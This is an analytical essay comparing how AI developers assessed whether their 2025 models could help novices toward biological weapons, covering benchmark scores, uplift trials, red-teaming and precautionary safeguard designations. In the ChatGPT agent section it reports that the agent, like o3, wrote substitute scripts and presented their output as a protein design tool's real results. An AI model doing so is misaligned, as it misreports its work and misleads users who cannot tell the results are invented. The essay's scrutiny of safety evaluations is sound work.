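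There are good reasons not to treat that 83 percent as proof. It was the best of five attempts, and an attacker who lacks expertise may not know which of five answers to trust. (Anthropic preferred the average on another biology test for this reason.) The improvement over earlier models came mainly from the design part of the task rather than the laboratory protocols. And a computer-based task, however long, cannot show what a novice would manage with the output. Still, Anthropic had set the 80 percent mark in advance, and the system card does not explain why passing it on one task was not enough to rule the capability in.

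The weapons questions gave the opposite impression. Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33, the same number as Sonnet 4 and far short of the 27 needed to reach the bar. Anthropic put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score at 18 in this card, after reporting 17 in February, and warned that human grading made the test unreliable. The bar is also peculiar because it requires a model to match specialists with doctorates on more than 80 percent of the questions, while the capability threshold concerns help for people with an undergraduate science degree, who could benefit from an adviser well below that level. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, called the thresholds for both this test and the planning trial "absurd".

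Anthropic relaxed its threshold for the Virology Capabilities Test. In February it had required expert-level performance in every subdomain, but in May it required only that a model match the experts' average of 22.1 percent. All the Claude models did, so the company called the test saturated, meaning it no longer separated safe models from dangerous ones. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, because the best published score was still o3's 43.8 percent. The test could still measure plenty of further progress, but with the threshold at 22.1 percent, it could no longer rule out that a model was dangerous.

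Anthropic's treatment of LAB-Bench changed in the opposite direction. In February it had said that these laboratory questions were too easy to rule anything out. In May, as Stein-Perlman pointed out, it reported that the new models were below the threshold without mentioning that earlier judgment. Opus 4 fell short only because it did badly at interpreting scientific figures. Another SecureBio test concerned the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, and no Claude model passed all of its steps.

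The human experts were more worried than the question-set results alone would justify. Deloitte's biosecurity staff spent three days questioning versions of both models with and without safeguards, and reported on whether release without ASL-3 protections would meaningfully increase the risk. They found "substantially increased risk" from Opus 4 in certain steps toward a weapon. Several of Anthropic's outside testers said the model behaved qualitatively differently from any they had tried before. Deloitte's staff also found critical errors that would have stopped "many actors". This was a more limited reassurance than in February, when Anthropic reported without qualification that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's errors would have prevented real-world success.

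These results support the finding that Opus 4's status was undetermined. One virology score was above its rule-in threshold, while the score on the weapons questions was well below theirs. The planning trial and the red-teaming, the two sources closest to actual misuse, both indicated that the model gave more help, but not enough to produce a workable plan. Ho and Berg largely agreed with the decision because they thought the tests revealed only a limited amount.

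Anthropic also had to show that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, the next level up, whose biological threshold concerns substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It stated this conclusion confidently, though on thinner evidence. One expert spent two days with the model and found some uplift in at least one area, but no overall advance on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models scored clearly below the rule-out threshold on four of six computational biology tasks. Many answers on the other two exceeded the lower threshold, though Anthropic found that models could sometimes score highly by looking up published results. On questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms, Opus 4 averaged 45 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41 percent. SecureBio had not completed a human baseline for these questions, but its researchers expected experts to score about 10 percent.

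Much of the case against ASL-4 was therefore that Opus 4 was no better than a model Anthropic had already cleared. For the last of these tests, the company recognised the weakness of this approach and warned of a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the crossing of a threshold.

### Why Claude Sonnet 4 stayed under ASL-2

Sonnet 4 scored 55 and 63.5 percent on the two long virology tasks, within the middle zone that Anthropic described as "requiring additional evaluation". The model also exceeded the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test. If Anthropic had required every test to rule out the capability, Sonnet 4 would have needed ASL-3 as well.

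Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4 "remains below our rule-in threshold" on the virology tasks. But its policy required it to show that the model was unlikely to have reached the capability threshold, and a score below 80 percent does not show that. Such a score would be enough under a policy that required safeguards only after proof of danger. In its separate report on the protections, Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds of concern", which is hard to reconcile with a score in the middle zone on both tasks.

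The company had better reasons than these. In the planning trial, Sonnet 4 helped participants much less than Opus 4 did. Deloitte's experts judged Sonnet 4 similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly below Opus 4, and did not think its improvements were significant enough to increase harm. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Sonnet 4 did worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The evidence that Sonnet 4 was less dangerous than Opus 4 is quite strong. In the planning trial, the groups using the two models differed by 21 points. Even if the ± figures are 95 percent intervals, the margin on that difference is about 17 points (√(13² + 11²)), so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The experts, who worked separately from the trial participants, ranked the models the same way.

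However, both models could be above the threshold, or both below it, even if Sonnet 4 is less capable than Opus 4. Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic repeatedly made this comparison, which "doesn't mean that Sonnet 4 lacks dangerous capabilities". He also complained that the company never explained what most of its thresholds meant or which tests the decision depended on.

Anthropic could reply that its policy does not require a model to pass every test. Sonnet 4's middling virology score called for more evidence, which the company collected from a trial with human participants and from biosecurity specialists. Both sources supported treating Sonnet 4 as lower risk, and both are closer to real misuse than a score on a computer-based task. Anthropic had handled Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same way when that model's virology score was inconclusive. On this account, the two May decisions are consistent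 because staff weighed all the evidence, gave most weight to the human tests, and found that those tests raised concern about Opus 4 but not Sonnet 4.

This reconstruction is plausible, but readers have to work it out themselves, and it relies heavily on a trial in which the Sonnet 4 group used an earlier version of the model. Anthropic thought that version was "likely less capable" than the released one, so the ratio of 1.70 may be too low. Anthropic planned further analysis and testing but did not expect the results to change its determination.

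The comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the same weakness that Anthropic had identified in one of its ASL-4 tests. Under the revised rubric, the uplift ratio in the planning trial was 1.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. Anthropic measured uplift against a fixed baseline partly so that the results would reflect the cumulative effect of small increases like this one. The 1.70 ratio was therefore a better reason to clear Sonnet 4 than the model's similarity to an older one.

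Anthropic revised the system card in July and September 2025 and listed no changes to the biology results. On 5 September it wrote that Claude Opus 4 was still the only model family with the new classifiers, and that it applied them when it could not rule out that a model could help an attacker.

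## July and August 2025: OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 as High capability

OpenAI made three decisions about biological capability within three weeks. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, the first product it treated as High. On 5 August it released gpt-oss, two models that anyone can download and run, and judged that they did not reach High. Two days later it released GPT-5 and treated the system's main reasoning model as High. On most biology tests, all of these models scored close to o3, which OpenAI had placed below High in April.

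### The argument from cumulative gains

ChatGPT agent joined two earlier products, deep research and Operator, a tool that carried out tasks on websites through a visual browser. OpenAI built it on a model from the same family as o3 and added a terminal for running code. It set out its reasons for the High treatment in one paragraph of the system card, which amounts to an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

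1. OpenAI's previous models were already on the cusp of High capability.
2. ChatGPT agent is an incremental improvement on them.
3. Each recent improvement may look minor when considered alone.
4. Together, improvements like these can move a model across the threshold.
5. OpenAI therefore applies the High safeguards now, although it has no definitive evidence that the model has crossed.

The best-supported part of OpenAI's reasoning is that small gains add up, since it measures them against a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021. Its claim that earlier models were on the cusp of High capability is harder to assess because it had not said what result would have qualified them as High.

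OpenAI wrote that such steps "can move the model across the High capability threshold", which leaves open whether this one did. Its argument does not identify which step crosses the threshold. OpenAI could hardly have been more exact, because "meaningful" help has no sharp boundary and no one can identify the test score at which advice becomes helpful.

A precautionary decision doesn't need such a point, though. Suppose a company believes the line lies somewhere within the next ten small gains but has no idea where. After one gain, the chance that it has crossed the line is 10 percent. After three, the chance is 30 percent, even though the third gain was no more likely than the first to be the one that crossed it. The company should act when the total chance exceeds the risk it is willing to run, even if it never learns which gain crossed the line.

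OpenAI did not say how much risk it would accept. If the company in this example tolerated only a 2 percent chance, the figure from the earlier calculation, it would have to act after the first gain. By that reasoning, OpenAI should have acted in April, if not in February. The argument explains why OpenAI could apply safeguards in July without proof, but not why the same argument didn't cover o3, the gap that Stein-Perlman's objection had exposed. OpenAI may not have had the full set of safeguards ready in the spring, which would be an understandable reason for waiting but unrelated to what o3 could do.

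Once OpenAI has treated one model as High because it was slightly more capable than a model on the cusp, the same reason applies to every later model that is at least as capable, until a test shows that the whole series is below the High threshold.

Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, defended the decision on social media, writing that it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development*). He conceded that OpenAI could not say for sure whether the model would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but wrote that "the risk is very real". He added that the view that models merely replace a search engine may have been true in 2024 but was "definitely not true today".

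These statements are compatible if a real risk means a chance too large to ignore. Like Anthropic, Barak argued that the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill protects against biological weapons more than the scarcity of materials does. He said a ChatGPT agent without safeguards could narrow the knowledge gap by giving advice closer to that of a subject matter expert. The tests support this claim about knowledge better than they would support one about laboratory skill.

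The public easily mistook the precaution for a finding. The headline on Nolan's article in Fortune presented OpenAI as warning that the model could aid weapon development, and Nolan wrote that the High classification meant the model could give novices meaningful assistance. That is the definition of High, but OpenAI had treated the model as High without finding that it met the definition, as Nolan made clear further down.

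### The evidence on ChatGPT agent

The question sets that OpenAI had used for o3 showed little change. The results below are for versions of ChatGPT agent with browsing.

| Test | Human comparison | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions | Average of 40% | Above it, but no higher than earlier models |
| 108 laboratory protocols with an error to fix | Scientists with PhDs: median 42%, consensus 54% | Best score of any model, but below both |
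| Unwritten know-how and troubleshooting | 80th-percentile PhD 63%, expert consensus 80% | Between the two |
| Long questions on five stages of creating a biological threat | None given | Over 20% at every stage, as was o3 with browsing |

ChatGPT agent's gain over o3 on the protocol test, the clearest gain on OpenAI's own tests, appears only after a correction to o3's score. In April OpenAI reported 43 percent for o3 with browsing and without refusals, just above the median scientist. In July it plotted a lower figure for o3 after further work to remove "contamination", cases in which a model with a browser finds the answer online instead of working it out. ChatGPT agent beat the corrected figure, but its score of under 42 percent was lower than the one OpenAI first published for o3.

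SecureBio, the non-profit behind the Virology Capabilities Test, found a more definite improvement, though in a narrower area. Eight of its staff used a version of the agent without refusals. They judged it better than o3 on tasks that benefit from finding and comparing many sources, and roughly equal to o3 on tasks that benefit little from this. They also gave it 15 virology questions that o3 usually failed and 10 that o3 always answered correctly. Like o3, the agent answered the easy ones and failed the hard ones.

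The difference showed in World-Class Biology, a test that highly experienced biologists wrote to capture expertise few scientists have. SecureBio picked ten questions that depend mainly on a thorough literature search and that o3 typically got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. The sample is so small that an agent no better than o3, with a 15 percent chance on each question, would still get four or more right about one time in twenty. Because SecureBio chose questions that suited the agent's strengths and o3's weaknesses, the result can't be generalized to the average biology question, but it does agree with what the testers saw elsewhere.

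Two of SecureBio's virologists spent about ten hours trying to get harmful help from ChatGPT agent. According to OpenAI, they found that it cited sources, including obscure publications, more accurately than earlier models and was better at handling background, experimental design and practical advice in a single request. It partly succeeded in a simulated attempt to obtain a pathogen despite an established control, and avoided an error that had usually stopped earlier models. SecureBio concluded that the agent's ability to retrieve and analyse many sources gave it some qualitatively new capabilities that a malicious user would value.

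Other results were poor. The agent could not install or run a protein design tool, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's results. o3 had done the same. This is a serious fault for novices, who cannot tell that the results are invented. While SecureBio was testing the agent on two further question sets, the product apparently changed and began answering after a single reasoning step of about 15 seconds. The agent then scored below o3 on those sets, probably more because of the change than because of the model's ability.

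OpenAI separately invited seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a version without refusals. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. They found it close to a subject matter expert on knowledge questions but less reliable on tasks that required it to act, such as using biological software, where it sometimes gave incomplete answers or hit technical faults. The experts thought it might reduce days of research to minutes.

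The experts expected graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields to benefit most, because they already have laboratory experience and judgement. An undergraduate with some biology would still lack practical skill, and the model made errors that could set back even a "semi-experienced" user by months and cost thousands of dollars. The experts saw the real threat as a resourceful, persistent novice.

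OpenAI's High capability threshold concerns people with "a basic relevant technical background", which describes the undergraduate better than the graduate student. The experts were most confident about uplift for people with somewhat more training than that. For people with only a basic background, they described the help as real but probably not enough by itself. The framework does not specify whether such help is "meaningful", and seven experts' impressions after a few hours each could not have settled the question.

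The tests support the premise that ChatGPT agent was an incremental improvement. It improved mostly at finding and combining published information and showed little sign of progress on the practical troubleshooting skills that novices most lack. The agent was also some distance below Critical, the level above High. Specialists from Signature Science, a company that does national security work in the life sciences, tested whether the model could help design new biological threats. They found it summarised the literature well but gave no significant help beyond existing resources, and they rated none of their sessions Critical.

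### The novice quizzes

OpenAI also ran a study with people who had no background in biology, which comes closer to measuring uplift than any question set does. It first tested the method on experienced red-teamers without biosafety training. A vendor then recruited contractors with backgrounds in other STEM fields. Participants spent at least a day getting used to ChatGPT agent and then took two 60-minute quizzes, one with search engines and other ordinary resources and one with the agent as well. Each quiz asked for 10 to 15 long answers about producing either abrin (a plant toxin) or anthrax. Graders gave partial credit for answers that were specific and complete.

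OpenAI measured the effect with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores (the standard deviation). It designed the study to detect a *d* of 0.6, which it called a large effect. At that size, the average participant with the agent would outscore about 73 percent of those without it.

The study then tested whether the effect was greater than 0.6. The *p*-values were 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax, so the data gave no support for an effect that large. Testing instead whether the effect was smaller than 0.6 would give *p*-values of about 0.05 and 0.01. The study is therefore evidence against a large effect, borderline for abrin by the usual 0.05 standard and clearly meeting it for anthrax.

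That still leaves smaller effects to consider. OpenAI did not give a range for *d*, but its averages and margins allow a rough estimate. For abrin, the 95 percent margins of 4.3 and 7.9 points imply standard errors of 2.2 and 4.0. The standard error of the 5.8-point difference is therefore √(2.2² + 4.0²), or about 4.6 points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 9 points. Dividing the difference and its margin by the pooled standard deviation, about 23 points, converts them to *d*. The same method works for the anthrax figures.

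| | Abrin | Anthrax |
|---|---|---|
| Without the agent | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) |
| With the agent | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |
| Difference in points (estimated range) | +5.8 (−3 to +15) | −0.9 (−13 to +11) |
| Estimated *d* (range) | 0.26 (−0.14 to 0.65) | −0.03 (−0.48 to 0.42) |

Both ranges include zero as well as moderate effects of 0.3 or 0.4, so the study did not establish whether the agent helped. Even a moderate effect would matter for a weapon that could kill thousands, but with groups of this size, an ordinary one-sided test would detect a true effect of 0.3 only about 40 percent of the time.

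Averages may also be the wrong thing to measure, because the experts had identified the threat as unusually resourceful novices, and a study of averages is badly suited to finding them. If the margins are ordinary 95 percent intervals, individual abrin scores varied about twice as much with the agent as without it, which suggests that some people did much better with it and others much worse. The anthrax scores had no such pattern, so this may be chance.

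A more basic limitation is that the participants apparently worked with the safeguards switched on. They used a pre-deployment version of the product's web interface. When describing another exercise, OpenAI said this interface included the model's safety training and early versions of the system that monitors and blocks answers. OpenAI also lists the study among the safeguard tests in the system card and later calls it a "novice uplift safeguard test".

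If so, the quizzes did not measure the model without safeguards, which is what the High threshold concerns. Similar scores with and without the agent could mean that it could not help much, or that it could have helped a lot but refused. OpenAI did not report how often it refused. A third group using a version without refusals would have distinguished between these explanations. Anthropic's planning trial gave participants such a version, which may be one reason its ratio for Claude Opus 4 was 2.53 while OpenAI's abrin scores give a ratio of 1.13. The two ratios are not directly comparable, though, because the tasks differed too much. Anthropic allowed up to two days and asked for a whole plan.

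The quizzes seem easier for OpenAI to pass than a test that matched its own threat model. The threat model describes an attacker who consults the model persistently for weeks or months, and traces in detail how someone might acquire or modify a respiratory virus. The quizzes lasted an hour and concerned a toxin and a bacterium, neither of which spreads from person to person as a respiratory virus does. The participants had no training in biology, so they may also have had less background than the novice in OpenAI's definition.

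OpenAI acknowledged that the exercises were "not a perfect proxy for real world conditions" and claimed only "some additional reassurance" from them. Elsewhere in the card, it less carefully cited the study as showing that novices were "unable to gain significant uplift", and used this to argue that a user was unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless-looking answers. The quizzes support only the weaker claim that an hour with the product, with its safeguards in place, did not greatly improve people's answers on two topics. They are not evidence for or against the precautionary designation.

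### GPT-5 and organisational readiness

GPT-5 combines several models behind one interface, with a router that sends most questions to a fast model, gpt-5-main, and harder ones to a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) designates only gpt-5-thinking as High, including gpt-5-thinking-pro, a setting that uses more computing power to reason along several lines in parallel. OpenAI gave the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini the same biological safeguards without announcing a designation for it. Neither the designation nor the safeguards applied to gpt-5-main. A user could therefore switch between a model treated as High and one that was not within a single conversation, depending on the router's estimate of each question's difficulty.

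The card's introduction repeats OpenAI's explanation for ChatGPT agent almost word for word, including the lack of definitive evidence and the "precautionary approach". In the biology section, OpenAI dropped the argument from cumulative gains and gave a different reason. It wrote that the model "remains on the cusp" of the capability and that it was treating the model as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates".

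This may be because that argument depends on a new model adding to the total gain, and the test results showed that GPT-5 added hardly any in biology. ChatGPT agent still had the best score for fixing protocols, and o3 for unwritten know-how. As before, all the models scored below the median scientist on protocols, and between the 80th-percentile expert and the expert consensus on know-how. OpenAI switched the virology questions to the harder format that Anthropic had used, and all the models beat the expert median of 22.1 percent.

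OpenAI also added a new test, TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 procedures that they had used in their own laboratories and that were not available online, then wrote three questions about mistakes in each. Using unpublished procedures avoided the contamination that had made the protocol results harder to interpret. Twelve other PhD scientists took the test, and OpenAI adopted their 80th-percentile score, 36.4 percent, as its indicative threshold. This was an improvement on April, when OpenAI had published no such thresholds for its biology tests. Of the models tested, gpt-5-thinking scored highest, one percentage point above o3.

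SecureBio's results were just as close. It ran each of the question sets below ten times.

| SecureBio test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| The same, questions without images | 46.0% | 44.8% | not given |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
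| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | not given |

With refusals removed, GPT-5 and o3 were again about equal on longer tasks such as designing DNA fragments, though GPT-5 did slightly worse at programming a laboratory robot. SecureBio also concluded from manual testing that the two were broadly similar in capability.

On the human pathogen questions, gpt-5-thinking scored 53.7 percent, while a "helpful-only" version, trained not to refuse, scored 42.9 percent. The gap for o3 was similar, at 58.3 against 46.0. The released models therefore did better than the helpful-only versions on the questions they were willing to answer. The two versions of GPT-5 dated from different days in July, which may explain some of its gap. But removing refusals may also reduce a model's skill, in which case a helpful-only score is not an upper limit even for the model as it stands.

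The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute both evaluated GPT-5's biological and chemical capabilities, but OpenAI published only the UK institute's findings on the safeguards. Microsoft's red team examined the help that models gave novices and experts, and judged gpt-5-thinking safer than o3. That judgement concerns what the released model will agree to do, so it doesn't help determine whether the model crosses a capability threshold. OpenAI reported no new study with novices and relied again on the quizzes it had run with ChatGPT agent.

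The change of reason affects when OpenAI could remove the safeguards. Better evidence that a model has not crossed the threshold is a reason to remove them if OpenAI treats the model as High because it may have crossed, but if the purpose is to be ready for a later update, no test of the present model would justify removing them. Readiness is a sensible aim, and Anthropic had given much the same reason for Claude Opus 4. But it applied just as well to o3 in April, and it makes "High" less informative, because OpenAI used the label in July for a model that might have crossed the threshold and in August for one it described as still approaching it.

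### The open-weight models of the same week

OpenAI also had to decide whether its two gpt-oss models reached High capability, but it could not rely on the same safeguards because their weights are public. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that OpenAI cannot add protections or revoke access after release. Users can also train the models to stop refusing requests. Before release, OpenAI therefore trained a version of the larger model to comply with dangerous requests and to be as capable as possible in biology. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even this version did not reach High capability.

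The conclusion depended heavily on the comparison with o3. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the harmful version beat o3 by one point on OpenAI's test of unwritten know-how and did worse on its other biology tests. On SecureBio's four tests, it was about level with o3 on average. It answered written biology questions well but was below expert level at fixing protocols. It also could not read images, which limits its use in a laboratory where much of the evidence is visual.

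Most of these results put gpt-oss at or below the level of o3, which OpenAI had placed below High in April. They are reassuring only if that decision was right, and OpenAI had barely explained it. If o3 did give novices meaningful help, gpt-oss might too, since it did about as well on SecureBio's tests. GPT-5, released two days later, was also about level with o3 on those tests, yet OpenAI treated it as High after releasing gpt-oss for anyone to copy.

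OpenAI's decision to treat GPT-5 but not gpt-oss as High can be partly defended. OpenAI deliberately trained gpt-oss for harm and still found it weaker than o3 on most of OpenAI's own tests, which is a more demanding check than removing refusals. The readiness argument also does not apply to a model that OpenAI will not be updating behind its own interface. And OpenAI did not claim that GPT-5 had crossed the High threshold, so saying that gpt-oss had not crossed it is not strictly a contradiction.

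Precaution would have been a much larger burden for gpt-oss than for GPT-5, however, and this difference probably played a part. Treating GPT-5 as High meant monitoring its users and blocking some legitimate questions. OpenAI can't monitor a model running on someone else's computer, so treating gpt-oss as High would probably have meant not releasing it. In the earlier inequality, a larger burden *C* justifies tolerating a larger chance *p* that the model is dangerous, but the harm *H* is also larger because a mistake about an open model is permanent. OpenAI published no comparison of the two.

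OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already download. It compared the model with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, three open models from Chinese developers. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues noted that they had not trained the other models for harm, so the comparison understated what an attacker could get from them. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

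OpenAI had METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang review how it had tested the harmful version. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as most urgent. For example, it added an uncontaminated protocol test and replaced an outdated virology test.

Comparing a new model only with existing ones can miss the risk from cumulative gains. Wallace and colleagues cautioned that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of open releases could reach High or Critical "even without any clear step change improvements". OpenAI had added safeguards in July because of the same concern, but their August paper, which supported a release, raised it as a limitation near the end. They also forecast that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

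## August 2025: Google's early warning and the developers that made no designation

On 1 August 2025, between OpenAI's decisions on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think to subscribers. The model explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), it had reached the alert threshold for CBRN uplift 1, an early-warning mark set below the critical capability level (CCL). Google DeepMind said it needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the CCL itself. It released the model before settling this, with extra safeguards it described as precautionary.

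### The evidence behind the alert

Google DeepMind ran its full set of tests because it saw "exceptional differences" between Deep Think and the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro models. It tested a preliminary version that lacked the new safeguards and differed slightly from the released model.

Deep Think scored higher than the best earlier Gemini model on every multiple-choice test Google DeepMind reported. These were an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, three parts of LAB-Bench, and the biology and chemistry questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public test of hazardous knowledge. The company regards such knowledge as necessary but not sufficient for an attack.

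Experts also graded the model's answers to open-ended questions on biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, ranging from questions a non-expert might ask to ones that needed a doctorate and years of experience. Deep Think often gave more detail than earlier models and was sometimes more accurate. Some answers were potentially actionable, but the model did not consistently help with all the key steps where an attacker would get stuck. Google had reported almost the same thing about Gemini 2.5 Pro and taken it as a reason to place that model below the CCL.

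Google DeepMind named a red-teaming exercise and the model's general capabilities as the main reasons for the alert. In the exercise, eight internal and seven external experts worked through specific attack scenarios, looking at what an actor with few resources would need at each stage. They estimated how much more likely such an actor would be to succeed with the model, and how much time it would save. They judged that the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process.

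The experts disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, which makes their estimates hard to interpret. A model that doubles a 1 in 1,000 chance of success adds far less danger than one that doubles a 1 in 10 chance, although the uplift factor is the same. Google DeepMind published neither the baseline estimates nor the estimated uplift. It also reported no trial with novices, so its evidence was closer to OpenAI's expert sessions for ChatGPT agent than to Anthropic's planning trial.

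Outside testing groups reported milder interim results. They found better planning and some actionable technical help, but also errors that only an expert would notice, which limits how useful the help could be to a novice.

Google DeepMind withheld the details of its threat models to prevent misuse. This is reasonable, since attackers could use a list of the steps that stop most of them to decide what to work on. But it doesn't explain why the company left out the experts' average estimates or the result that triggers an alert. Ho and Berg had similarly argued in June that fear of spreading dangerous information could not account for everything developers omitted.

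### What Google did without declaring the threshold reached

Google DeepMind used the language of a precautionary designation in the card's discussion of safeguards, writing that it had added them because it "cannot rule out" that Deep Think had reached the CCL. Staff argued in an internal safety case that the safeguards were adequate for the risks they had identified, and the company's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the case before launch.

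The biological part of Google DeepMind's framework did not clearly require this much for a model that had only set off an alert. The company gave Deep Think much of the treatment due to a model at the CCL, but left open whether it had reached the CCL. The decision was very close in substance to Anthropic's and OpenAI's, although Google had no equivalent of the "ASL-3" or "High" label for the model.

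Outsiders could not assess the safety case because the company published only a short description of the safeguards. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an online comparison of four developers, found almost no information in the card about how the safeguards worked or how robust they were.

As with ChatGPT agent, some press coverage presented an uncertain result as established. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reported that the model had crossed "a critical threshold in some risk areas". It said the alert meant that Deep Think could provide enough knowledge to significantly aid low-resourced actors, which is close to the definition of the CCL.

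### The cyber alert and the November report

Google had already reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro met the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, and had responded by adding safeguards and testing more often. Deep Think also met that threshold, but Google stated that neither model had reached the cyber CCL. Google therefore reported alerts both when it had found that a model was below the CCL, as with cyber, and when it did not know whether the model had reached it, as with biology.

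Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published in November, shows how a developer can support such a finding in public. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in the company's older set of cyber tests, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, so it stayed above the alert threshold. Google DeepMind then gave it 13 new challenges that simulated complete attacks, and it solved none from start to finish. Readers can see from these results why the company thought the model was below the CCL, even if they disagree about whether the new challenges are realistic enough.

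Google DeepMind gave much less detail on biology. It wrote that it initially could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the CCL, the question it had left open in August, but that its "subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met". It did not publish or describe the analysis.

The definition of the level had also changed in the meantime. In September, Google DeepMind adopted version 3 of its framework, under which a model reaches CBRN uplift 1 if its help to actors with low or medium resources, in a set of reference scenarios, leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale". The old definition covered only low-resourced actors and their ability to cause mass casualties. Including more actors makes the level easier to reach, but expected harm also depends on how likely an attack is to succeed in practice, so a model could become more capable without reaching the level. The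 company did not say which definition it had applied to Deep Think.

Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached even the biological alert threshold under the new framework. This is surprising, because Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on at least one part of LAB-Bench and about as well on the Virology Capabilities Test. The new definition is one possible explanation. Another is that Google's experts had a different task in November, when they compared the model's help at each stage with a prepared summary of what the internet alone could provide. They found minimal uplift, mostly in time saved. Outside testers also found that the model might save time for technically trained users, but that it was little help to people with less training and sometimes hindered them. Deep Think's parallel reasoning may also have made it better than Gemini 3 Pro at long problems. Google's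 published results aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The company also considered preliminary results from a laboratory trial with novices, although that trial had used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. It kept biological safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution.

Google DeepMind also filled the gap in its rules that Deep Think had exposed. The company wrote that it now designates a model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" if the evidence cannot exclude that possibility, and adds safeguards accordingly. This formal status for undetermined models was in place by November, when the company announced that Deep Think did not need it.

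The three companies' decisions compare as follows.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and release date | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | ChatGPT agent, 17 July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, 1 August 2025 |
| What it declared | ASL-3 protections apply, as a provisional precaution | Treated as High capability, as a precaution | Alert threshold reached; extra safeguards applied as a precaution |
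| What it left undetermined | Whether the model had reached CBRN-3 | Whether the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm | Whether the model had reached CBRN uplift 1 |
| Main reason | Tests did not rule the capability out | Small gains on models already "on the cusp" | Experts estimated substantial uplift in some stages |
| Safeguards at release | Classifiers and tighter security for the weights | Monitoring and blocking of dangerous answers | Measures to prevent dangerous answers, usage monitoring and account bans |
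| What came next in 2025 | Protections still in place in September | GPT-5's main reasoning model also treated as High | Company announced in November that the model was below the level |

### xAI and Grok 4

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July, eight days before ChatGPT agent. At the launch, Musk called the model "post-graduate, Ph.D. level in everything" (Axios, *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"*, 2025). xAI published no system card with the model and did not reply when Nolan asked whether one existed (*Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, 2025). She noted that xAI had promised to be open about model capabilities and risk assessments when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024.

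Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety and an adviser to xAI, denied that the company had done no safety testing. He said it had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

Researchers at rival companies were the most prominent critics. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run, and whether the results would have called for more safeguards. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who defended his company's decision on ChatGPT agent that same month, also complained that xAI had published no safety information on Grok 4. According to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*, he named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek as developers that usually published model documentation. Nolan pointed out that Google and OpenAI had also released models before publishing the accompanying reports, but those reports eventually appeared. In July, nobody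 outside xAI could tell whether Grok 4 had come close to any biological threshold.

xAI published its Grok 4 test results on 20 August, about six weeks after the model's launch. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes "expert-level biology capabilities" that significantly exceed human baselines and identifies them as the area of highest concern. For these tests, xAI removed the model's safeguards and used only text questions.

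| Test | Human experts | Grok 4 for developers | Grok 4 on the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1% | 60% | 71% |
| BioLP-Bench (finding the error in a laboratory protocol) | 38.4% | 47% | 44% |
| WMDP biology questions | not given | 87% | 88% |

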